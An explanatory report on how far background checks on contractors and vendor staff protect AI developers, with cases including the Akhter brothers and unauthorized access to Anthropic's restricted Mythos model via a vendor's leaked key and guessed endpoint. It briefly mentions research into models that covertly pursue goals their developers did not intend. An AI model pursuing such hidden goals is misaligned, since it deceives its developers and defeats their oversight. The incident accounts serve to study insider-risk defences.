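# Background checks on contractors and vendor staff in AI development: what they can and cannot stop

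## Who outside an AI company works on its models, and what is a background check?

A background check is a search of records about a person, which an employer or client usually buys from a commercial firm before the person starts work. Most technology companies use these checks. AI companies have a particular reason to care how good the checks are, because non-employees, or contractors in the broad sense, do a good deal of the work of building and testing their models. Some contract directly with the AI company, but many are vendor staff, who work or freelance for an outside firm that the AI company pays, or for one of that firm's subcontractors.

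Suppose a vendor supplies someone to test a model that the developer has not released to the public, and the person's background check reports only that they have no criminal record. The developer then knows that the checking firm found no conviction under that person's name in the court records it searched. Nobody has asked why the person wanted the assignment, or who else might want to see what is on their screen. Whether the check is enough to justify giving the person an account depends largely on what the account lets them see and do.

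### The workers and what they can reach

The largest group is probably the people who produce training data. Data labelling means marking an example with the judgement a model should learn from it, such as which of two answers is better. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes general marketplaces for small online tasks, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, from newer platforms dedicated to labelling, such as Surge AI, Scale AI, iMerit and Karya. Recruitment can start with just an advert. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man from Brighton, about to start a PhD in literature, who came across the work through an online ad for Outlier, which Scale AI owns.

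Vendors also sell the judgement of specialists. In October 2026 CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* reported that one such vendor, Mercor of San Francisco, had more than 100,000 freelancers. They included a physician who had helped train a model to interpret laboratory results and a music producer who gave feedback on two versions of the same lyric. Both also had full-time jobs. People who do this work see prompts, outputs, and the instructions and scoring criteria for the task. Some never learn whose model they are training. These workers do not normally have access to the developer's code or the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

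Evaluators and red-teamers get closer. Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and red-teaming attacks it to find out where its safeguards fail. Developers do both in-house, but they also bring in outside organisations such as Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describe three levels of access for such organisations:

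- With black-box access the evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, and gets only basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the interior, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. It may also let the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of the evaluator's choosing.
- White-box access takes in the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

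A tester's version of a model may also be more dangerous than the one the public gets, because tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do before the developer has added safety measures. Hurel and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators access to versions without those measures, where appropriate. The "one model" in the example above could therefore have no safeguards, and black-box access would be enough to misuse it.

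Agency engineers, whom a staffing firm places in the developer's teams, are a different case because they work on the code. Someone who has to repair a training program must be able to read it. Whether they can also copy the weights depends on how finely the developer divides permissions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues for stronger vetting of employees and contractors who handle weights, training data, proprietary code or new algorithmic techniques. Among contractors, agency engineers are the most likely to fit that description.

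The last group is suppliers, which includes technicians who maintain the machines in a data centre and staff of the firms whose software runs on a developer's systems. They may have no account on the model, but the weights are stored on some machine, and a person who administers that machine may be able to reach them without going through a login page. Hurel and colleagues describe access to this layer as the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

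### What could go wrong

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access helps someone cause each kind of harm. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Some of their ratings follow, with a dash where they marked a pairing as not applicable.

| What the person can reach | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from its methods | Tampering with it | Exposing it by accident |
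|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | medium | low | – | low |
| Weights and internals, to read | high | medium | – | high |
| Weights and internals, to change | medium | – | high | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | high |
| The machines it runs on | medium | low | medium | medium |

The ratings are the judgment of Hurel and colleagues, who drew on 39 experts, three workshops and published research, with support from Google. They call the ratings indicative and had only evaluators in mind. Most of the table should still apply to other outside workers, because the ability to copy model weights doesn't depend on which firm employs the engineer.

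Unauthorized use looks like the mildest harm. In April 2026, a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks and was offering only to selected partners. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg, the group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, together with information from a data leak at Mercor. The group built simple websites with the model, but a group with harmful aims would have had the same access.

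Leaks can be worse, because a developer cannot recall a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame both human and technical errors.

Someone can steal from an AI company without taking a model's weights, by putting enough questions to the model and training another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done it to OpenAI's models. That is why even prompts and outputs have a "medium" rating in the table. A company's methods are also worth stealing. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The secrets included custom hardware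 designs and software for advanced training.

That engineer was an employee, but vendors also know parts of their clients' methods, and one vendor may know parts of several rivals' methods. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*, an article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. In November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company was also seeking business from Chinese model developers. This isn't improper in itself, but a freelancer who moves from one project to the next may bring along a fair idea of what a competitor is trying to teach its model, and how.

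A person who slips bad examples into the training data can change how the finished model behaves for everyone who uses it. The "medium" rating that Hurel and colleagues give here is probably too low for labellers, because they have in mind an evaluator who sees the data and uses that knowledge to plan an attack, whereas a labeller writes the data. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, remark that the people who fine-tune AI systems for technology companies tend to be badly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". Some vendors have other workers review each worker's output, which should limit what one person can do alone.

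### Who counts as an insider

Security specialists disagree on who counts as an insider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair people. Martin and Mercer use the word only for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

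Under CISA's definition, the tester becomes an insider when the account opens and remains one after it closes, while under Martin and Mercer's, the tester may never become one. CISA's broader definition is more useful for screening, because whoever runs a check has to decide before any betrayal has occurred. Here, an insider is anyone with authorized access who could misuse it, whether an employee, a contractor or a member of a vendor's staff.

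### What a standard check contains

A background check combines several checks, each on one fairly narrow question. Gekker and colleagues write that standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Martin and Mercer also include identity documents and education, and many employers also check the right to work and sanctions lists.

- Identity: are the documents genuine, and do they belong to the applicant? Specialists call this identity proofing. It differs in kind from the other items, which look up a name and take for granted that it is the applicant's own.
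- Right to work: does the law allow this person to take this job in this country? The answer turns on nationality or immigration status and has no bearing on honesty.
- Criminal record: has a court convicted this person of an offence that still appears in the records the firm searches?
- Employment: did the person really hold the jobs on the application, at the dates given? For Martin and Mercer the point of asking is to find out whether the application is honest.
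- Education: did the university award the degree? A vendor that sells the judgement of physicians has a commercial reason to ask this as well.
- Sanctions lists: does the name appear on a government's list of people with whom businesses may not deal?

If the developer in the example had bought all six checks, it would know much more about the tester than it does from the criminal search alone, but still nothing about debts, foreign contacts or motive. Vetting is an inquiry into such things, through interviews and financial records, that ends in a judgement about whether the person is trustworthy. Governments carry it out for posts with access to secrets. Screening is the general word for both background checks and vetting.

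The vendor often arranges the check, so the developer may not have been involved. A class action alleges that Mercor collected background checks on applicants and shared them with partners in violation of federal regulations.

### Where the check sits in personnel security

Personnel security means managing the risk from people whom an organisation has trusted with access. Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's agency for protective security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, discuss it in a paper from April 2025. The paper is mainly about AI systems that might turn against the organisations using them, and what personnel security could teach people who worry about that. As groundwork, Martin and Mercer describe how organisations defend themselves against human insiders and sort the defences into three categories.

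Pre-trust measures come before the decision to trust somebody, and the standard example is pre-employment screening. In-trust measures begin once the person has access. They include continuous monitoring, software that detects unusual behaviour or data leaving the network, and confidential channels for colleagues to report concerns. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support all the other measures.

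All six items on the list are pre-trust measures. In the tester's case, the check could do nothing more once the account opened. An in-trust measure, such as the developer reviewing its logs, could later reveal that the tester was extracting thousands of answers. Giving someone at the developer the job of reading those logs falls under foundations.

The scheme sorts measures but does not estimate how well any of them works. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in empirical evidence, and they consider the discipline immature compared with cyber security. They are confident, however, that insiders adapt to whatever defences they meet and that no single process can be a complete answer.

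Hurel and colleagues similarly combine screening with other controls in their recommendations for outside evaluators. They recommend security screening of personnel to prevent theft of the model, alongside session logging, query limits and working environments that do not allow export. They also include third-party vetting among their controls on weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm. For accidental exposure, they recommend training and secure handling but no screening of individuals, which is reasonable because an honest person can still leave a file in the wrong place.

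## What can an ordinary background check stop?

A background check works best on an applicant who has told an easily checked lie, or whose record already contains what the employer is worried about. The Society for Human Resource Management gives two examples from First Advantage, a company that sells checks. First Advantage found that a company's new chief financial officer had a past arrest over a cheque fraud scheme, and that a candidate for company president had claimed a false degree. The examples show that some applicants for senior jobs lie about things one call to a university would expose, but because they come from a seller, they don't show how often checks find anything.

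Calling to verify credentials is also worthwhile for freelancers who train AI models. Someone who falsely claims to be a physician and grades a model's medical answers can train it to give bad medical advice without meaning any harm. A confirmed match on a sanctions list is also simple to act on, but the check catches only people whom a government has already listed and who apply under the listed name.

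Checks may also deter some people from applying. A person with a fraud conviction who learns that a vendor searches court records might well apply elsewhere. This could be a benefit, but it is hard to count people who never applied, and some may go to another vendor that serves the same AI company. Deterrence also depends on what applicants expect the search to find. Someone whose conviction is old or in another country may reasonably expect it to find nothing, while a harmless person with a minor offence may stay away.

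The best argument for checks is probably that they can catch someone who has misused a contractor's access before and would do it again. A well-documented example comes from government software rather than AI.

### The Akhter brothers

The Justice Department's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*, from October 2015, describes crimes that Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twins from Virginia, committed in their early twenties. While Muneeb was doing contract work for a data company in Maryland, he broke into its database to help the brothers' own business win contracts. He also stole the card details of thousands of a cosmetics company's customers. Sohaib had a contract position at the State Department, where he looked up personal information on dozens of people, including a federal agent who was investigating him. He then tried to install a hidden device in one of the department's buildings to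 keep his access, but broke it while installing it.

Both pleaded guilty on 26 June 2015. That October a federal judge sentenced Muneeb to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24, with three years of supervised release for each.

Afterwards they went back to technical work. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg News investigation, reports that Muneeb worked for a major bank and a defence contractor, and Sohaib for a small telecom company. Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores records for some of them, then hired them both as engineers. In this report's terms, the brothers were vendor staff. Their position was much like that of an agency engineer at an AI developer, because they worked every day on machines that held a client's most sensitive material.

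Opexus had run background checks on both twins. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company said the checks covered seven years and were consistent with government and industry standards, but that it should have applied "additional diligence".

The seven-year window is enough to explain what went wrong. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives Muneeb's start date as 2 October 2023 and Sohaib's as 27 March 2024, so their windows went back to October 2016 and March 2017. Both pleaded guilty in June 2015, so Muneeb's conviction fell outside his window by about fifteen months and Sohaib's by about twenty-one.

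Several other checks could have caught them:

- A longer search. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, which would have covered the convictions. But the same record would pass a ten-year check in 2026, so the longer window postpones the problem without removing it.
- A search of the right courts. The brothers' convictions were federal. A firm that searched only county and state courts would have missed them, however far back it went.
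- A web search. CyberScoop notes that the press had covered the earlier crimes widely, and that anyone could find the details by typing in the brothers' names.
- A close look at past jobs. Counted from the day of sentencing, Sohaib's prison term ran to October 2017 and Muneeb's to January 2019 if they served them in full. Both terms reach into the seven years that Opexus checked. Somebody going through the dates might have asked what the brothers were doing then, although their more recent jobs were real and would have looked reassuring.

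A client eventually found Sohaib's record. Opexus wanted him to work with the inspector general's office of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The work would have given him access to sensitive bank data, so the agency required a check for a type of security clearance. Claims Journal reports that FDIC officials then learned of the convictions and warned Opexus's head of information security. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that certain clearances would come through. He said they never did and that the company kept moving him from task to task. If that is right, Opexus let him start work before the more thorough check was complete.

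By then the brothers had misused their access. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that on 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib took the password from the commission's database, and it was later used to open that person's email account.

On 18 February Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting. It disabled Sohaib's account but not Muneeb's. Over roughly the next hour, according to the indictment, Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information. If Opexus had closed both accounts before the meeting, the databases would probably have survived, even without a better background check. Closing the accounts then would not have prevented the password theft, because the brothers took the password while they were still trusted employees.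 To prevent that, Opexus would have had to find the convictions sooner or restrict what its engineers could look up.

Both brothers were convicted. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, reports that Muneeb has since written to the court from prison to try to withdraw his plea. Sohaib also signed a plea agreement, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) records that he changed his mind partway through the hearing and later chose to represent himself. On 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court's calendar lists a sentencing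 hearing in the case for 16 December 2026.

Opexus was certified under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, which requires contractors to have policies on screening staff. Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, raised this in a letter asking how the company had missed two employees' convictions for hacking the State Department (Senate HELP Committee, 2026). But a company can follow its screening policy and still hire people with such convictions. An AI developer whose contract only requires a vendor to "conduct background checks" is in the same position as Opexus's clients were, unless it also asks how many years and which courts the checks cover.

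### How well a record predicts misconduct

The Akhters did again what they had done before, but for most jobs the evidence that a criminal record predicts later misconduct is much weaker than their case suggests.

*Criminal Background and Job Performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) compared the personnel records of employees with and without a criminal record, mainly in call centres. Those with a record were no more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, and much less likely to quit. They were slightly more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct, but only in sales, not in customer service. The employers had already vetted these workers and judged them acceptable, so we can't infer from the result what would happen if employers stopped vetting. It is also weak evidence about engineers who can copy model weights.

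*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged their organisations' computer systems. Thirty percent of the insiders had a previous arrest, so a perfect search of arrest records would have flagged about 15 of the 49. An ordinary check would have flagged fewer, since many arrests never lead to a conviction. The study had no comparison group of harmless employees, and arrests are common in the United States, so the 30 percent figure may not mean that saboteurs are more likely than their colleagues to have been arrested.

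There is also a respectable argument for ignoring old convictions. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) followed people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to find how long a person must go without a new arrest before the record stops being informative. After 7.7 years without one, someone first arrested for robbery at 18 was no more likely to be arrested again than other people of the same age were to be arrested.

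On that evidence, a seven-year window is defensible. It spares many people who are no longer a particular risk, and the law in some places forbids checking firms to report older convictions. But Blumstein and Nakamura measured the average risk of arrest for any offence. An employer filling a post with access to government databases cares about one narrow kind, misuse of access, and these applicants had committed it while working for a contractor. It seems sensible to treat an old conviction for misusing access very differently from an old conviction for robbery, and to search further back for posts where misuse of access would matter. For a labeller who sees only prompts and outputs, the longer search would mostly turn up offences irrelevant to the work.

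### When the search itself goes wrong

All this assumes that the checking firm reports the record correctly. *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) tested that assumption by comparing the official state records of 101 people with two commercial reports on each person, one from a background check regulated by US federal law and one from an unregulated online service.

| Share of the 101 people with at least one error | Regulated check | Unregulated report |
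|---|---|---|
| An entry that was not in the official record | 60% | 50% |
| An entry missing that was in the official record | 90% | 92% |

The people in these figures all had records, often with several entries, and a check counted as an error if it missed even one charge. An employer might still have seen the others, so the figures don't mean that nine checks in ten miss a person's record entirely. If an applicant has only one conviction, though, missing that entry means missing the whole record. The opposite mistake, a false entry, harms people who have done nothing wrong, or who did something much less serious than the report suggests.

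Many of these errors come from matching records to people. Police can tie an official record to a person's fingerprints, but a commercial firm usually has only a name and a date of birth. Its search may return a stranger's conviction if the name is common, or miss the applicant's own if a court clerk spelled the name differently. The indictment in the Akhter case also lists Sohaib as Suhaib, and Muneeb as Munib and Mickey. Nothing suggests that the spelling misled Opexus's checking firm, but a firm that searched for only one version of each name could have missed a record. The search is even less likely to find an applicant's record if the applicant gives somebody else's name.

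### Workers with little to find

The records may also be accurate but contain nothing incriminating. In October 2014 Muneeb Akhter applied for a position with a defence contractor and lied about his hacking and his past jobs on the form required for a government background investigation. He got the position. He had been breaking into computers for about a year, but no court had yet convicted him of anything, so even a thorough criminal record search would have come back clean. The prospect of a government investigation evidently didn't deter him.

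He was about 22 at the time, a typical age for someone starting out in technical work. Someone that young has had only a few years to acquire an adult record, and many legal systems seal or restrict juvenile records. There may be one previous employer to call, or none. A clean check is therefore nearly automatic, and it is much weaker evidence than a clean check on a 50-year-old physician who has held a licence, several hospital posts and a mortgage.

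AI vendors recruit data workers in many countries, and a checking firm can't buy the same information in all of them. In Germany, for example, the authorities issue a certificate of conduct to the applicant, so a private employer relies on the applicant to hand it over. Where local courts keep their own files and there is no public national index, whoever runs the check has to know which court to ask. A freelancer who grew up in one country, studied in a second and now lives in a third needs three searches, but a vendor that pays by the task may buy only the one for the current address.

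If the criminal history section of a report says only "no record found", the vendor's client can't tell how thorough the search was. The screening firm may have searched twenty years of court files, or made one query in a country where the applicant arrived last spring. A check finds only what somebody recorded under the name the applicant gave, in the places and years the firm searched.

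## Would a check stop someone who takes the job to get access?

A check usually won't stop someone who takes the job to get access, unless a court has already convicted them of something similar. Someone who wants to see an unreleased model can take a job testing it and give a real name, a real degree and real past jobs. Every answer on the form will be true, and none will show why the person applied. The Akhter brothers, by contrast, did have convictions, which a checking firm missed.

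In the Claude Mythos incident of April 2026, a group of hobbyists benefited from a contractor's access to Anthropic's models. Nobody has established that the contractor took the job for that purpose, so the case can't settle whether a background check would stop someone who did, but it is a useful example for considering what a standard check would find.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to about a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organisations for defensive work only.

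Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and the account of one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but the public has little more than the source's word on how the group got in and what it wanted.

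Slashdot posted a long extract of Bloomberg's story. According to an unnamed source, the group met in a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search public websites for details developers have left exposed. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software from a company, which Bloomberg did not name, where they had done contract work evaluating those models. In the extract, this contractor and the unnamed source seem to be the same person. If so, we have only the contractor's own account of their motives.

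Even with permission to use some models, the group had to work out where to find the new one. It guessed the location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models, which the source said a data breach at Mercor had revealed. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes that breach to hackers. The group therefore combined one vendor's permission with data stolen from another, and a better check on the contractor would not have prevented the theft.

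The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc, and that its members had built simple websites rather than run cybersecurity prompts. The source also described this as an attempt to keep Anthropic from noticing, so the members evidently knew they weren't supposed to have access. The source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed much less at the time. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic also said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It did not confirm the contractor's role, the Discord group, the use of the Mercor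 data or the access to other models.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 14 August in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises it. Following up an outside tip in April, the company found that a small number of workers at its data-labelling vendors had used a software flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform. The workers used the key on models outside their assigned work, and for roughly two weeks the models they could reach included Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

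This is very probably the incident that Bloomberg described. The month, the model and the vendor environment all match, and so does the two-week gap between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. But neither summary of the Risk Report mentions the Discord group. Bloomberg's source also described one contractor who evaluated models, and an educated guess about where the model was, while Anthropic described several contractors who labelled data, and a flaw that gave them a key. Both descriptions could be true of one event, since knowing the model's location would be of little use without a key that worked there. If so, the contractors did more than use an existing permission beyond its limits.

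The August account also rests on Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but has not done so (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Neither account explains why anyone took the work. A member of the channel may have applied for an evaluation job to reach unreleased models. It is just as possible that someone who already had such a job joined the channel out of shared interest, or that the group approached someone who had one. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the worker got in first and then gave others access to the model, which would fit any of these explanations. Pre-employment screening could have caught a bad intention only if the person had one before starting.

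### Trying a standard check on the contractor

Suppose the contractor took the job to get access. Suppose also that the company bought all six items of a standard check, though nobody has published what it bought.

The identity documents would probably have been genuine, because nothing in either account suggests a false name. A right-to-work check would not have revealed an interest in unreleased models. A criminal record search would have helped only if the contractor had a conviction, and belonging to a Discord channel is not a crime. Past jobs and education would have counted in the applicant's favour if they were real, since a company that evaluates AI models wants people who know about them. A sanctions check would not have revealed the interest either, because governments don't put hobbyists on sanctions lists for it.

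All six results could therefore have been clean and correct. A longer search in the right courts would have found the problem with the Akhters, but in this case, searching more years and more courts would probably still have found nothing.

Anthropic's Risk Report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to The Next Web. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threat from known rather than new chemical and biological weapons, so these are the less sophisticated of the attackers it plans for. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have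 got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

That admission is striking because it concerns people who might want to build a weapon. It doesn't show that a full standard check would also have failed, because the vendors' checks may have covered less. But it is hard to say which of the six items in a standard check would have stopped a chemistry graduate with no convictions.

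### Four kinds of access seeker

People seek access for different reasons, and a check is slightly more likely to stop some of them than others. Nobody has measured this for AI vendors, so the ratings below are judgements based on what each item of the check can reveal.

| Could this item expose them? | Curious enthusiast | Leaker | Person paid to share access | Agent of a rival or a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
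| Identity | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Right to work | no | no | no | rarely |
| Criminal record | rarely | rarely | sometimes | rarely |
| Past jobs | no | rarely | rarely | sometimes |
| Education | no | no | no | rarely |
| Sanctions lists | no | no | no | rarely |

Curious enthusiasts want to use a model before other people can, and perhaps to show it to friends. If Bloomberg's source told the truth, the Discord group fits this description. Enthusiasts are the hardest to tell apart from good applicants, because vendors hiring evaluators want people who try every new model the day it comes out. Many will also be too young to have much of a record.

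A leaker wants to make something public, out of principle or for attention, and court records don't show a person's principles. A previous employer may have fired the person for leaking, but many employers confirm only job title and dates, so a call to check past jobs may not reveal it.

Money trouble would be the telling evidence that someone means to sell access, but a standard check doesn't cover finances. It does cover convictions for fraud and theft, which probably give it its best chance of a useful result anywhere in the table, although a person selling access for the first time will have none.

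An agent takes the job on behalf of a competitor or a government. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks in the filing include people seeking employment under a false identity and outsiders putting pressure on employees. Good identity proofing has a real chance of catching a false identity, but no chance of catching a genuine engineer whom a government has recruited. A competitor's agent might list that competitor as a past employer, but so would many honest applicants, because engineers in this industry change companies often.

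Anthropic's security standard for its model weights covers criminals, activists and corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, ai.rud.is notes. The company says no leading AI developer can currently withstand such insiders.

The categories also overlap. An enthusiast who shares a login with a few friends can't control what they do with it or whom they know. The Discord group got into Mythos with a contractor's permission and a lucky guess. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had, but that doesn't follow from the group's success. Still, a government that placed or recruited one contractor at the same company could presumably have got at least as far, and would have had no reason to reveal it to a journalist.

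### Permission for one model, access to another

The company might reasonably have hired the contractor even if it had known everything about them. The job was to evaluate certain models. According to the source, the contractor had permission to do that, but the group then reached Mythos Preview, which nobody had cleared them to use. Anthropic's account also describes access beyond the job, since the key the contractors obtained worked on models outside their assigned work.

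Employers match the depth of a check to the sensitivity of the job. A vendor might reasonably decide that someone who compares two answers from a model already on sale needs only a basic check. If that person's account can also reach a model that finds flaws in every major browser, the check was too light, and the vendor won't know it. The vendor may not even have heard of the more dangerous model. The developer has to limit what each account can open before anyone can say how much screening the account holder needs.

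Other people in the Discord channel also gained access through the contractor's permission. Any checks the company ran covered only its own worker.

### Edward Snowden and strict vetting

Proper vetting may catch more than six record searches do, but it can also fail. The best-known example is Edward Snowden, a contractor who in 2013 gave journalists a large number of secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. He had a top secret clearance, which the government grants only after a much deeper investigation than AI vendors buy. People still disagree about whether he was right to disclose the documents, but that doesn't affect what vetting could have predicted.

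In June 2013 Snowden reportedly told the South China Morning Post that he had taken his last job, with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, because it gave him access to lists of computers that the NSA had hacked. He had held the job for only a few months.

Edward Snowden had already worked for the CIA and, as an NSA contractor, for Dell before he joined Booz Allen. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had begun copying documents in bulk in 2012, while at Dell. Investigators had therefore cleared him before the earliest known copying, and a contractor who changes employers normally keeps the clearance. To Booz Allen he would have looked like a safer choice than most applicants, since the government had already investigated and trusted him.

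The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears about whether strict vetting can catch a stranger who takes a job to get access. It is better evidence about someone who already has some access and moves to a job with more. AI contractors routinely make that kind of move between projects, and a vendor that relies on the check from the first project is doing roughly what Booz Allen did.

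A routine part of the check apparently did raise a warning about Snowden. Reuters reported in 2013 that screeners at Booz Allen had noticed possible discrepancies in what he said about his education, and that the firm hired him anyway. A firm that screens thousands of people finds many discrepancies, and almost none of them involve someone who is about to copy NSA files, so the decision looks more careless in hindsight than it would have at the time.

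### Why most flags are false

The trouble can be put in numbers. The following example is purely illustrative, since nobody knows the true figures for AI contractors.

Suppose 10,000 people work for AI vendors and 10 took the job to misuse the access it gave them. The base rate, the share of the group with the trait the check is meant to detect, is then one in a thousand. Suppose also that the check flags half of the access seekers and 5 percent of everybody else. These rates are generous for a search of criminal records and past jobs.

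| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access seekers | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless workers | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

The check catches five access seekers and misses five. It also flags about 500 harmless people, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of access seekers that the check flags and f the share of harmless people that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

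ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Because so few people are access seekers, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on f, the share of harmless people flagged, than on s, the share of access seekers caught. If a check caught all ten access seekers but still flagged 5 percent of the others, about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. If s stayed at one half, f would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.05 percent, or five of the nearly ten thousand harmless people, for half of the flags to be correct.

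The check is still useful. A flagged worker in the example is about ten times as likely as the average worker to be an access seeker, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely, but not enough to decide the matter. An employer that rejects everyone with a flag turns away a hundred harmless people for each access seeker it stops. If it ignores flags because they are nearly always wrong, it will eventually ignore a correct one, as Booz Allen may have done. The remaining option is a second, slower inquiry into all 505 flagged workers, which costs money and still does nothing about the five access seekers whom the first check cleared.

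Anthropic's review of its human feedback platforms gives a hint of how many people take a job to get access. The company had one of its models read every message sent during the eleven months without filters and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web, although a handful could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

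That is reassuring, given that 50,000 people had access and many vendors could have stopped almost nobody. It suggests that very few of those with access were trying to build a biological weapon with Anthropic's help. But the review wouldn't have picked up a labeller who shared a login with friends and built websites. It was weakest on red-teamers, whose job is to send harmful requests. Someone who took the job to get the answers would look exactly like a colleague doing the work, and the staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random.

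A low base rate is also less comforting when many people have access. Lindner was not surprised that Mythos leaked, because he thought thousands of people at the partner companies could use it. If the base rate is p, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one access seeker is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a base rate of one in a thousand, that is about 63 percent for a group of 1,000. If everyone in the group has passed the imaginary check, which misses half of the access seekers, the chance falls to about 41 percent.

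Giving only 100 people access, with no check at all, would bring it down to just under 10 percent. Not every developer can do its work with 100 people, and the people given access may not be a random sample. Still, in this example a shorter access list protects the model much better than the check does. Lindner counted people at the partner companies, whereas the Discord group came in through a vendor.

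### When a group can choose whom to send

The example's assumption that the check catches half of the access seekers might be fair for people who apply on their own, some with a record and some without. Half is too high if a group is behind the application, because the group can choose a member with no record to apply.

If each member of a group of five has an even chance of failing the check, independently of the others, the chance that all five would fail is one in 32. At least one member would therefore pass in about 97 percent of such groups. The group doesn't need trial and error to find that person, because most people know whether a court has ever convicted them.

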